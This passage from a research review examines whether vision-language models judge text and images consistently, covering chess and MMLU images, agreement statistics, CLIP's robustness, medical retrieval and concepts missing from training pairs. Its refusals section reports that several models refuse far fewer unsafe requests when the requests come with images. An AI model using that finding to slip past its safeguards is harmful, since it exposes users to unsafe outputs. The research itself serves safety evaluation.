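Van Sprang and colleagues tested whether the problem extends beyond pictures of text by asking six models yes-or-no questions about chess positions, such as whether a white bishop could capture a black pawn. They showed each position as a photograph, a computer-drawn diagram and text. The reported share of identical answers across the three formats ranged from 58.5% to 77.5%, depending on the model. GPT-5-mini was right 96.4% of the time with text and 94.0% with diagrams, but only 61.5% with photographs. At these accuracies, its three answers could have matched on at most about 65% of all questions, so its reported 77.5% presumably covers only positions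 that it had read correctly.

### Resolution and colour

REST+ tests whether the way a question looks in an image affects a model's answer. It presents each of 1,085 MMLU questions once as text and ten times as an image. Nine of the images combine three fonts with three resolutions (50, 100 and 200 dots per inch), and the tenth uses coloured text.

GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to every version of a question for 85.8% of MMLU questions in REST, but only 67.6% in REST+. Most of this drop could come from REST+ having more versions of each question. If each answer independently had a 95% chance of being the model's usual one, all three answers in REST would match it 86% of the time, but all eleven in REST+ would match it only 57% of the time. Scores on the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

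Resolution has a clearer effect, but it varies by model and depends on whether misread questions count. The table shows the share of identical answers at the lowest and highest resolutions.

| Model | All questions, 50 dpi | All questions, 200 dpi | Correctly read, 50 dpi | Correctly read, 200 dpi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 76.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 60.0% | 78.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
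| GPT-5-mini | 71.5% | 83.6% | 75.1% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 62.5% | 63.6% | 73.0% | 65.7% |

Excluding the misread questions removes the effect of low resolution for Claude Haiku 4.5, but much of it remains for Mistral-Small and GPT-5-mini. Low resolution can therefore change an answer even when the model can transcribe every letter. Gemma-3-12B seems more consistent at low resolution, but this may be a selection effect, because the questions it can still read at 50 dots per inch are probably shorter and perhaps easier.

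Fonts made little difference. Most models were more accurate with red or yellow text than with black (Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 86.8% in red and 81.9% in black), but this is weak evidence that colour matters. The benchmark assigns one of six colours to each question in turn, so only about 180 questions were red, which gives a margin of error of almost 6 points at this accuracy. If the black score covers all the questions, the two colours were also tested on different sets, and the red set may have been easier.

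### Why the share of matching answers misleads

Some answers match by chance. A model that guesses among four options gives the same answer in two forms 25% of the time and in three forms 6.25% of the time. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scored below chance on MMLU, at 2.3%, perhaps because it favoured different options in different forms. On the word problems, where guessing rarely helps, it gave identical answers to 20.3% of questions but solved only 0.2% in all three forms, so nearly all of its matching answers were wrong. Its matches on the word problems account for about three quarters of its overall score of 6.6%.

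Easy questions also raise the score. GPT-4V answered every typed factual question correctly, so its consistency on them had to equal its accuracy with images, 94%. In general, if a model is right with probability p in text and r in images, and success in one form tells us nothing about success in the other, the expected consistency is

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

For equations, accuracies of 80% and 58% give an expected consistency of 55%, and the observed consistency was 62%. Cohen's kappa, a common way to correct for expected agreement, divides the excess over the expected level by the largest possible excess, so 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means perfect agreement. For GPT-4V, kappa is 0.16 on equations, 0.38 on common-sense questions and 0 on factual questions. The factual questions were too easy to measure consistency beyond what accuracy predicts, so the kappa of 0 doesn't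 show that the model was inconsistent on them.

In an audit of moral judgements, a high overall agreement score could easily hide disagreement on the harder cases, because many everyday situations are uncontroversial. If 90 of 100 test cases are so clear that the model always judges the text and image versions alike, and it does so for only half of the other ten, the overall score is still 95%.

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests models' knowledge of everyday culture in 16 regions. The text version of each question names something, such as a food or a sport, and asks which of four regions it belongs to. The image version replaces the name with a picture and a phrase such as "this food". Across 12 models, average accuracy was 52.0% in text and 69.8% with images. The two answers matched on 62.5% of the items, but both were correct on only 42.2%.

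The true share of identical answers is probably even lower than 62.5%. The accuracies imply that models were wrong in both forms on 100 − 52.03 − 69.82 + 42.19 = 20.34% of items. This equals the difference between the two reported shares (62.53 − 42.19), so the first share counts every item that was wrong in both forms as a match. The same holds for each of the 12 models, apart from rounding. With three wrong options available, a model is unlikely to pick the same one in both forms every time, so the figure seems to measure whether both answers were right or both were wrong, as in the first GPT-4V study. If wrong answers were spread at random over the three options, only a third of the wrong pairs would be identical, and the share of identical answers would be about 49%.

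Ranking the models by their reported share of matching answers is also misleading. PaliGemma2, an open model from Google, has the highest share at 67.4%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 66.3%. But when PaliGemma2 was right in text, it was also right with the image 71% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's answers failed to match mainly because it got 31% of the items right only with the image. The 71% and 96% are more useful than the share of matches for someone who has good results in text and wants to know whether they carry over to images.

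### Refusals

Deciding whether to refuse an unsafe request involves judgement in the everyday sense more than solving a puzzle does, and refusing is clearly preferable. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refused the same 972 unsafe requests with text alone and with images.

| Model | Refused with text alone | Refused with images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% |
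| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |

The last two models are newer than any in REST, and their refusal rates still fell by 22 and 26 points. Both are smaller members of their families, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. The rates don't show how often a model changed its decision on the same request. GPT-5.4-mini must have done so on at least 26% of requests, but the figure could be as high as 60% if it also refused some requests only when they came with images.

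A model might refuse less often with images because it doesn't understand the request. MMALIGNER tests this in two ways. First, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash compared the two versions of each unsafe request, and judged that 97% and 98% of the pairs had the same intent. Second, GPT-5.4-mini classified the replies in which the four open models did not refuse. Between 83% and 98% of these replies addressed the request at least partly, and an average of 7% were off topic. The paper concludes that the models understood the requests but did not apply the same safeguards.

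This conclusion is plausible, especially because the two models that recognised the shared intent also refused less often with images. But a model that can identify an intent when asked directly might still miss it when answering a request. The second check also covers only the open models. It probably uses small samples, because the shares for LLaVA-NeXT are all multiples of one sixteenth, even though the model did not refuse more than 900 of the requests with images. The average of 92% includes partial answers, and only 61% of the replies fully addressed the request.

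### Moral and privacy judgements

Many moral questions have no agreed answer, so we can't count how often a model is right on both text and images. We can only measure how often its two verdicts agree, which is hard to interpret when one verdict is common. If a model calls 90% of situations acceptable in text and 90% acceptable in images, the verdicts would match 82% of the time even if they were unrelated. Agreement of 90% would then give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.44.

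Comparing only verdicts can also hide large differences. In the dilemmas from Yang and colleagues, LLaMA-3.2-90B was at least three times as likely with images as with text to sacrifice ten people for one. In both forms, its most likely answer was still not to act, so comparing verdicts would count this as a match. A test of moral consistency should therefore compare probabilities or ask each question many times.

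There is less evidence on privacy. According to van Sprang and colleagues, *Privacy-aware visual language models* (Samson et al., 2024) found cases in which models handle privacy differently in text and in images. Some difference may be appropriate. A photograph of a woman leaving a clinic shows her face, whereas the sentence "a woman leaves a clinic" identifies nobody, so a model that treats the photograph as more sensitive is responding correctly to a difference in content.

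### Can an image and a text have the same content?

The clinic example raises a problem for every test of judgement consistency, because a model may be right to judge the two forms differently if their content differs. The 2024 definition avoids this by requiring only that the conversion keep what is needed to answer a particular question. A photograph of a chessboard shows the grain of the wood and the light in the room, which the text leaves out, but neither affects whether a bishop can capture a pawn. The photograph and the text are therefore equivalent for that question.

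This works because the rules of chess determine which details matter. People disagree about which details matter in moral questions. For example, suppose a text reads "a man takes a stranger's wallet", and the photograph paired with it shows that the man is thin and has no shoes. Someone who thinks need can excuse theft has a reason to judge the photograph more leniently, while someone who thinks theft is always wrong does not. Whether the text and the photograph are equivalent depends on the moral view we apply, so a difference in the model's verdicts could be an inconsistency or a response to a relevant fact.

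Some statements are also hard to express in a picture. The *ValueGround* item about wives who earn more than their husbands makes a claim about couples in general, but a picture can show only one couple. A model could reject the general claim and still judge a picture of a tense couple more realistic than one of a happy couple.

Pictures can also make a question easier. In *BLEnD-Vis*, Tan and colleagues generated each image from a prompt that included the region, then asked the model to name the region. Clothing, buildings or landscape in the background could reveal the answer. Real photographs would probably contain similar clues, and accuracy with photographs chosen by people differed by only 1.7 points from accuracy with the generated images. Tan and colleagues suggest that the images provide cultural cues that the text lacks. This would explain why most models did better with images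 in *BLEnD-Vis*, whereas most did better with text in REST.

A high consistency score doesn't show that two forms are equivalent. In the 2023 GPT-4V study, one task replaced part of a question with a photograph that did not fully preserve its content. For example, a photograph of people doing jumping jacks replaced the words describing them, and the model had to choose where one might see this. Zhang and colleagues expected the answers to differ between forms, but consistency was 87%, higher than in four of the five tasks with supposedly equivalent content.

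To reduce the problem, researchers can first ask the model factual questions about the picture, as in the chess test, to check that it has noticed the relevant details. They can also show both forms to people. If people judge the photograph more leniently than the text, the model's leniency may reflect a difference in content rather than the modality. Researchers can also have the model describe the picture and then judge its own description. This makes the content more similar, but it tests a different procedure from judging the picture directly, and details missing from the description can't affect the verdict.

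Changing one detail in both the text and the image is often more informative than comparing a single answer from each. The man's bare feet appear in every version of the photograph, so their effect should largely cancel out when we compare two versions that differ only in whether he takes the wallet or returns it. The dilemmas from Yang and colleagues follow this design. Extra detail in the images could explain a constant difference between answers to text and images, but it can't easily explain why LLaMA-3.2-90B almost stopped responding to the number of deaths when the dilemmas came as images.

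## How well does agreement survive a change in the images or the wording?

Image classifiers usually become less accurate when the pictures change, even if people find the new pictures just as easy to recognize. According to Radford and colleagues, a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on naturally shifted images as on ImageNet's own test images. CLIP's zero-shot classifier reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75%. Because zero-shot classification depends on agreement between images and text, these tests also measure how well that agreement survives a change in the images.

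The usual tests keep ImageNet's classes and replace the pictures. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by repeating the original process. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against random backgrounds. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier network misclassified.

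A better classifier tends to do better on both the original and the shifted images, so high accuracy on shifted images doesn't by itself show robustness. In 2020 Taori and co-authors proposed a measure called effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on the original data predicts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write it as

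ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on the original and the shifted data. The function β, a curve fitted to many ordinary ImageNet classifiers, predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the original data. For example, most ordinary classifiers lose about 12 percentage points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses about 6. If these losses hold at an ImageNet accuracy of 75%, β predicts 63% on ImageNet-V2, but CLIP scores 69%, so its effective robustness is 6 points. An ordinary classifier that scores 80% on ImageNet and 68% on ImageNet-V2 does almost as well as CLIP on the shifted images, but its effective robustness is zero.

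### What made CLIP robust?

Compared with earlier classifiers, CLIP had more numerous and more varied training images, learned from language, used written prompts at test time, and had a contrastive loss. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images as the cause of effective robustness, because training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

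To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. This text included the correct class name for 94% of the images. They trained one model on the images and text with CLIP's loss, and another with the same image encoder on the images and class labels. Both followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

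They then removed nearly all the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP does become robust. They first trained an image encoder on the photographs alone, using SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered versions of the same picture. They labeled 1.7 million photographs with a simple text search for class names in the captions, and used these to train a classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the photographs and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

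Prompts made little difference to robustness. In more than a hundred experiments, Fang's team found that the choice of prompt could change accuracy substantially, but it raised effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Random guesses are equally bad on both sets of images, so mixing them in lowers accuracy and also shrinks the gap in accuracy between them. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures alone also produced little or no effective robustness.

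Fang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of training images is almost entirely responsible for CLIP's robustness. They have strong evidence that this robustness doesn't require much language, since the classifier trained with hardly any language was about as robust. Their evidence about the contrastive loss is weaker. Their YFCC classifier also had contrastive training on pairs of images, and the contrastive models without that image-pair training were trained only on ImageNet's narrow range of photographs. They also trained a classifier from scratch on the YFCC labels, but its accuracy was too low for a useful comparison.

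Training on a "diverse" collection also doesn't make a model robust to every shift. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six sources of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each. Stock photographs from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and pictures from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2, all six sources gave about the same effective robustness.

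Mixing the sources averaged these strengths, though Nguyen's team had expected that it might combine them. Training on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from across the web, gave effective robustness between that of the two sources alone, and so did training on all 30 million pairs. Adding data can therefore make a model more accurate overall while reducing the robustness to one kind of shift that its best source provided.

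### From photographs to drawings

CLIP may be robust because its training images included pictures like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this with drawings, paintings and other renditions. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and kept only images that the classifiers sorted with high confidence. At least 7.9% of LAION's images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's.

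They then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

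Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. Replacing some photographs with renditions restored the lost accuracy, so the missing renditions must be the main cause. The filter that removed renditions also discarded many ambiguous images, which could have contributed to the loss. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million.

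Some researchers from this team had argued in 2023 that overlap with the test sets did not explain CLIP's performance, because it stayed high after they removed near-duplicates of the test images from the training data. Their new classifiers showed that about 11 million renditions had remained in that training set, so the model had still trained on many other drawings.

On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on photographs was about as robust as models trained on ordinary web images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues' claim that web-scale training gives only an illusion of generalisation is too strong for photographs. The photograph-only model's 17.8% accuracy on renditions is far above chance, although a few renditions that slipped through the filter may have helped. Models that had seen more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Some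 of what a model learns from photographs therefore carries over to drawings, but much less than CLIP's original scores implied.

A related criticism concerns the measure itself. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the result depends on which test set counts as the original. ImageNet is familiar data for a model trained on it, but CLIP trained on something else. The paper therefore predicts shifted accuracy from several test sets at once, chosen to cover the training data of all the models. With two sets the prediction becomes

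β(a, b) = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b

where a is accuracy on ImageNet, b is accuracy on, say, YFCC images, and the weights come from a regression across models. As Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, report, adding YFCC as a reference left no model significantly more robust than the others, CLIP included. CLIP really does lose less accuracy than ImageNet classifiers when ImageNet's pictures change. But this advantage may say more about which images it already knew than about how it handles unfamiliar ones.

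Fine-tuning also shrinks the advantage. Crabbé and colleagues compared CLIP image encoders before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet and found that robustness fell, although most models kept a significant part of it. An audit of the original encoder would therefore overstate the robustness of a fine-tuned version.

### Noise and other corruptions

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP has high effective robustness on natural shifts but shows no improvement over standard models on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with synthetic corruptions such as added noise.

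Even slight noise can be a problem on an unfamiliar task. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings of clean handwritten digits and compared it with a network trained on the digits from scratch. Both did equally well on clean digits. At the mildest of ten noise levels, accuracy fell over 40 points more with one type of CLIP encoder than with the network trained from scratch. When the team rotated the digits instead, CLIP was only slightly worse at small angles and much better at large ones. They suspect that CLIP's training data contained few noisy images, which would fit the results for drawings.

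The experiment shows that noise can move image embeddings so far that a classifier that worked well before no longer does. It doesn't directly show that noise breaks agreement with text, because these classifiers did not use CLIP's text encoder. The same study found, with other networks, that the best models at one noise level could lose more than 10 points of accuracy at the next, so high accuracy under mild noise is poor evidence of high accuracy under slightly stronger noise.

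### Two ways that captions could help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, dispute that the images explain everything. They argue that the contrastive loss and detailed captions help a model to ignore misleading features, and prove this for a simplified model. Each image and each text has a list of features, such as how cow-like the animal is or how grassy the ground is. After training, the similarity of an image with features uᵢ and a text with features vⱼ is approximately

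s = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the average product of image feature i and text feature j over the training pairs.

Suppose the model has to separate cows from another animal, and nearly all the training cows stand on grass. The animal feature averages 1 for cows and −1 for the other animal, with a variance of σ² because cows look different from one another. The ground feature is close to 1 for grass and −1 for other ground, and it matches the animal with probability p. The similarity of an image to the prompt "cow" is then approximately

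(1 + σ²) × animal + (2p − 1) × ground

With σ = 1 and p close to 1, the animal counts about twice as much as the ground. A typical cow on a beach has an animal feature of 1 and a ground feature of −1, so it scores 2 − 1 = 1 for "cow" and −1 for the other animal, and the model classifies it correctly. The animal gets the extra weight σ² because the loss also contrasts cow pictures with the captions of other cow pictures, which Xue and colleagues call intra-class contrasting. If the captions describe the individual cows, the animal's details help match each picture to its caption, whereas the grass is much the same in every picture.

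In this setting, an ordinary classifier trained on labels correctly classifies at most a third of the images where the ground is misleading, while the contrastive model correctly classifies 69% of them. If the captions mention only "cow" and not what the cow looks like, both features count about equally, and the contrastive model's accuracy on these images falls to about 50%.

The second mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, uses details from other classes. If every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, an ordinary classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. But a picture of a wolf might have a leafless tree in the background, and if its caption mentions the tree, the contrastive model can learn that trees need not be green. Let the misleading feature be α times as strong as the true one, and let both appear in other classes at β times their usual strength. With m pairs of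 classes, Xue and colleagues prove that the contrastive model classifies every image correctly if

β²m > α²(1 + β)/(1 − β) − 1 + β²

When the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the true one (α = 10) and β = 1/3, an ordinary classifier scores at most 60%. The contrastive model's guarantee applies only with more than 3,584 classes (m > 1,792). If the misleading feature is only twice as strong, 130 classes are enough.

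The proofs assume linear encoders and a simplified loss without the softmax. They also assume that the prompt for a class represents the class's real-world average, so "cow" has no association with grass even though nearly all the cows in the training images stood on grass. This second assumption makes the problem easier, because a real text encoder learns what "cow" means from the same skewed pairs as the image encoder.

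Experiments on real data partly support the theory. Xue's team trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using COCO and another captioned collection, and tested them on six shifted versions of ImageNet. Among models with equal accuracy on the original data, the contrastive models were more accurate on shifted images than ordinary classifiers. Replacing the captions with class labels reduced this advantage. In separate models trained from scratch, removing the contrast between pairs of the same class also reduced robustness. But the contrastive models were less accurate on the original data, and their absolute accuracy on shifted images was only comparable to the ordinary classifiers'.

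These results can be reconciled with those of Fang and colleagues. A Flickr title such as "A Phone Call at Night" describes little of what the picture shows, so under the theory, such text should help little. Still, the choice of images seems to matter more. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP model only on photographs, with the usual loss and ordinary web captions, and it did poorly on drawings. The two mechanisms can change how much weight a model gives to the features in its training images, but they can't make up for a style of picture that is missing from those images.

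### A cow on a beach

A model can also fail on an unusual image because it has learned the training captions perfectly. Suppose the training data contain only three kinds of image and two captions:

| Image | Share with caption "cow" | Share with caption "beach" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| Cow on a beach | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Empty beach | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| All images | 46% | 54% | 100% |

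People who photograph a cow on a beach write "beach" four times in five. As derived earlier, a perfectly trained model scores a caption by the logarithm of how much more often it accompanies this image than images in general. For a cow on a beach, the scores are

"beach": log(0.80/0.54) = 0.39

"cow": log(0.20/0.46) = −0.83

Zero-shot classification therefore gives "beach" a probability of 77%. This is a reasonable prediction of the caption, but it is wrong for a user who wants to know which pictures contain a cow.

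The usual test, on new images with the same mix as the training data, would hardly reveal the problem, because the model finds 90% of the cows and classifies 95% of all images correctly. But if the user's photographs show only cows on beaches, it finds none of the cows.

More data of the same kind would not help, because these scores are already the ones that training aims for. Even if cows on beaches became twice as common, at the expense of cows on grass, "beach" would still score higher than "cow", at 0.32 to −0.74. How people caption these images matters more. With the original mix of images, "cow" would score higher if fewer than about 53% of the captions for cows on beaches said "beach".

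Fuller captions might help too, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. If every picture of a cow on a beach had the caption "a cow on a beach", none would be paired with the single word "cow" or "beach". Both ratios would be zero, and the formula could not rank them. The result would then depend on how the text encoder relates the single words to the longer caption. The theory of Xue and colleagues assumes an answer, because its linear encoders add up the features of a text.

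The same thing could happen in an audit of moral judgements. If people who caption pictures of street festivals rarely mention a pickpocket in the crowd, the embedding of a photograph showing the theft may lie closer to "a festival" than to "a theft". Another classifier might still detect the theft from the image encoder's output, so this error would not show that the encoder had failed to represent the theft.

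### Changes in wording

The wording of a text can change through a typing error, a synonym or a rearranged sentence. When someone searches images using a text with embedding t, the order of two images with embeddings x₁ and x₂ depends on the sign of t · (x₁ − x₂). Such a change in wording moves t by some vector δ, which changes this value by δ · (x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the two images have a similarity of 0.8 with each other, and the first image's similarity to the query is 0.02 higher than the second's. The distance between the images is about 0.63, so a δ of length 0.02/0.63, or about 0.03, can reverse their order if it points in the worst direction. The old and new queries would then have a similarity of 0.9995. In a space with 512 dimensions, a δ in a random direction would typically need a length of about 0.7 to reverse the order, which would lower the similarity between the queries to about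 0.74. Real rewordings do not move the query in random directions, and a changed word may well affect the feature that separates the two images. A high similarity between two versions of a sentence is therefore weak evidence that they will retrieve the same images.

In *Toward Robust and Harmonious Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval*, Li, Yang and Peng (2025) study retrieval when queries differ from a model's training data. They built 20 benchmarks with artificial corruptions and real shifts, covering image-text search and searches involving video and sound. The shifted queries were less evenly spread through the embedding space, so different queries were harder to tell apart. They also lay further from the items being searched and matched the right items less consistently. A wider gap need not change the rankings, but less consistent matching directly harms the search.

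The team's remedy updates the model as new queries arrive, with a separate loss term for each of the three problems. They warn that simpler update methods can make the model lose general knowledge from its original training. Such updates would also complicate an audit, because the model answering queries would no longer be the one the auditor tested.

### Medical images and reports

Medical images and texts both differ from ordinary web data. In *Beyond Symmetric Alignment*, Gambetti, Soares and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general-purpose dual encoders, including recent ones such as SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, on two everyday collections, COCO and Flickr30k, and two medical ones. ROCO contains several types of medical image with captions, and MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays with radiology reports. The table gives averages over the models and over the two collections of each kind.

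| Measure | Everyday data | Medical data |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of matched pairs minus mismatched pairs | 0.202 | 0.039 |
| Structural agreement (CKA) | 0.459 | 0.203 |
| Modality gap relative to spread | 0.734 | 0.721 |

Pair similarity and structural agreement both fell sharply, but the modality gap did not change significantly, so monitoring only the gap would not have revealed the shift.

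Retrieval accuracy also fell. When the models searched for the text that belonged to an image, the top result was correct for 87.3% of images in Flickr30k, 18.9% in COCO, 4.1% in ROCO and 0.0% in MIMIC-CXR. Every model scored zero to three decimal places on MIMIC-CXR, so the newest encoders did no better than the older ones.

It is unclear how much of this comes from poor alignment. Retrieval results differ greatly between Flickr30k and COCO, though both contain everyday photographs, which shows that retrieval depends heavily on the collection, probably including its size. Restrepo and colleagues also found that CLIP's embeddings of chest X-rays are very similar to one another. If many patients have similar findings, their reports will be similar too, so even an excellent model would have difficulty picking out the exact report and would give matched and mismatched pairs similar scores. A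 test that counted any medically equivalent report as correct would better separate the effect of poor alignment from that of similar reports.

Gambetti and colleagues also ask which modality is responsible. They find the directions along which the image embeddings vary most and measure how strongly the text embeddings vary with them, then repeat this with the roles reversed. The two scores were about equal on everyday data, but on medical data the image-based score was higher by 0.049. This means that the medical texts follow the main variation among the images better than the reverse. The researchers conclude that medical images contain richer structure than their reports. The difference could also arise if reports vary in phrasing or templates that have no visible counterpart, which they also suggest. Their experiments can't determine the cause.

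The average of the two directional scores has a correlation of 0.969 with retrieval on medical data, and the paper recommends using this average to predict performance. However, the correlation pools results from ROCO and MIMIC-CXR, and a large difference between two collections can produce a high correlation even if the score cannot rank the models within either one. On everyday data the correlation was −0.540, which Gambetti and colleagues attribute to models ranking differently on COCO and Flickr30k.

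Medical training did not solve the problem either. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical data, had image and text embeddings with a similar overall arrangement on ROCO. Their CKA was 0.623, well above the general models' average on everyday data. Yet the model's top result was the right text for only 4.7% of ROCO's images and almost none of the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR.

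## What happens to concepts and combinations that the training pairs did not teach?

A system that joins an image model to a language model can fail to name a zebra in a photograph, even when the image model recognises zebras and the language model can answer questions about them. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by removing a few concepts from the image-text pairs used to train the two models to work together.

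### Removing a concept from the training pairs

The two small systems, with 210 million parameters, each combine an image classifier with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The classifier was trained on ImageNet photographs without captions. Both models were left unchanged, and only an adapter between them was trained, on COCO's images and captions. One system writes captions, and the other picks the right text for an image, as CLIP does. The concepts missing from the adapter's training pairs were zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush.

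The large system was LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open multimodal language model with seven billion parameters. LLaVA normally uses CLIP's image encoder, which has already learned from captions, so the researchers replaced it with an ImageNet classifier. They added ten concepts, such as volcano and violin, for a total of fifteen, and trained three models, each with five concepts left out.

To remove a concept, they deleted every pair whose text named it and every pair whose image was too similar, according to CLIP, to a text such as "a photo of a zebra". This removed at most 9% of the data. They then tested each system on about 100 pictures per concept. The systems that generate text had to name the concept, while the retrieval system had to choose the right text from 1,000, one for each ImageNet class. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

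| System | Detection without the concepts | Detection with full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small, retrieval | 3.8% (0.2% to 9.2%) | 81.0% (47.3% to 99.4%) |
| Small, captioning | 1.2% (0.0% to 3.0%) | 84.0% (57.9% to 98.6%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% (11.9% to 32.8%) | 87.3% (80.0% to 94.1%) |

Some of the intervals are wide because the small systems have only five concepts and detection varies between concepts, but the two intervals do not overlap in any system. More powerful adapters raised the captioning system's detection rate only slightly, from 1.2% to at most 2.2%. LLaVA's language model still identified the concepts when asked about them in text, so it had not forgotten them.

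LLaVA's wrong answers suggest that it still received some visual information. It described two bananas as peeled oranges and one zebra as "a black and white striped giraffe", reporting the stripes but failing to connect the animal with its name.

A calculation shows how a linear adapter could produce such errors. Suppose that the image model's vector for a zebra is an equal mix of its vectors for a giraffe and a horse, plus a part at right angles to everything in the training pairs. The pairs don't determine where the adapter should send this last part, so we ignore it. The adapter sends the rest to an equal mix of the text vectors for "giraffe" and "horse". If the words "giraffe", "horse" and "zebra" all have a similarity of 0.5 with one another, this mix has a similarity of 0.87 with "giraffe" and "horse" but only 0.58 with "zebra". To rank first, "zebra" would need a similarity of more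 than 0.75 with both other words.

Knowledge about zebras can transfer from the image model to the language model without any zebra pairs, but only if both models relate zebras to other concepts in a similar way. This kind of transfer does happen between languages. In 2013, Mikolov and co-authors found that a linear map between English and Spanish word vectors could translate words absent from its training data. Gideoni and colleagues take the failure of such transfer with images as support for their claim that vision and language cannot be linearly aligned.

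Some information may still pass between the modalities without pairs, despite this failure. The retrieval test counts an answer as wrong even if the right text ranks second out of 1,000. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, Schnaus and colleagues did far better than guessing with rotations computed without any pairs. Coarse structure can be enough to tell a horse from a ship without being enough to pick the exact name from a thousand.

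### Why did the larger model detect more?

LLaVA detected the missing concepts in 21.5% of pictures, far more often than the small systems. One possible reason is that its longer descriptions may include objects based only on the setting, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by asking LLaVA to name only the main object, in at most eight tokens. It still detected the missing concepts in 19.6% of pictures, so longer descriptions explain little of the difference.

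Some pairs may also have escaped the filter. At first the team removed captions with "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", and the roughly 20 pairs that remained made the model detect toothbrushes much more often. With a stricter image filter, accuracy fell to about half, possibly because the original filter had missed some pictures of the concepts. But a stricter filter also removes pictures that only resemble a concept, such as other round, flat foods for pizza, and these might legitimately help a model generalise.

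Scale might help, as the team acknowledge. The comparison can't isolate its effect, because LLaVA also had different training data and more test concepts, and the team adjusted LLaVA's language model during training but kept GPT-2 fixed. If half of the 21.5% comes from leaked pairs, the remaining 11% would still be above the small systems' rates but far below the 87.3% that LLaVA reached with full training data.

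### Rare concepts

Most concepts appear in web data, but many are rare. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in five collections of image-text pairs. They counted a pair only if the caption contained the concept's words and an image-tagging model found the concept in the image. They then compared these counts with the performance of models trained on each collection.

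Each tenfold increase in the number of training pairs that include a concept raised CLIP's accuracy on that concept by roughly the same number of percentage points. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy for CLIP models that all use a ViT-B/16 image encoder.

| Training collection | No pairs found | 1–10 pairs | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
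| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

For CC-12M, each tenfold increase in the number of training pairs for a concept adds about 10 points of accuracy on average. If the trend continued, raising accuracy from 57% to 67% would take ten times as many pairs, and reaching 77% would take a hundred times as many.

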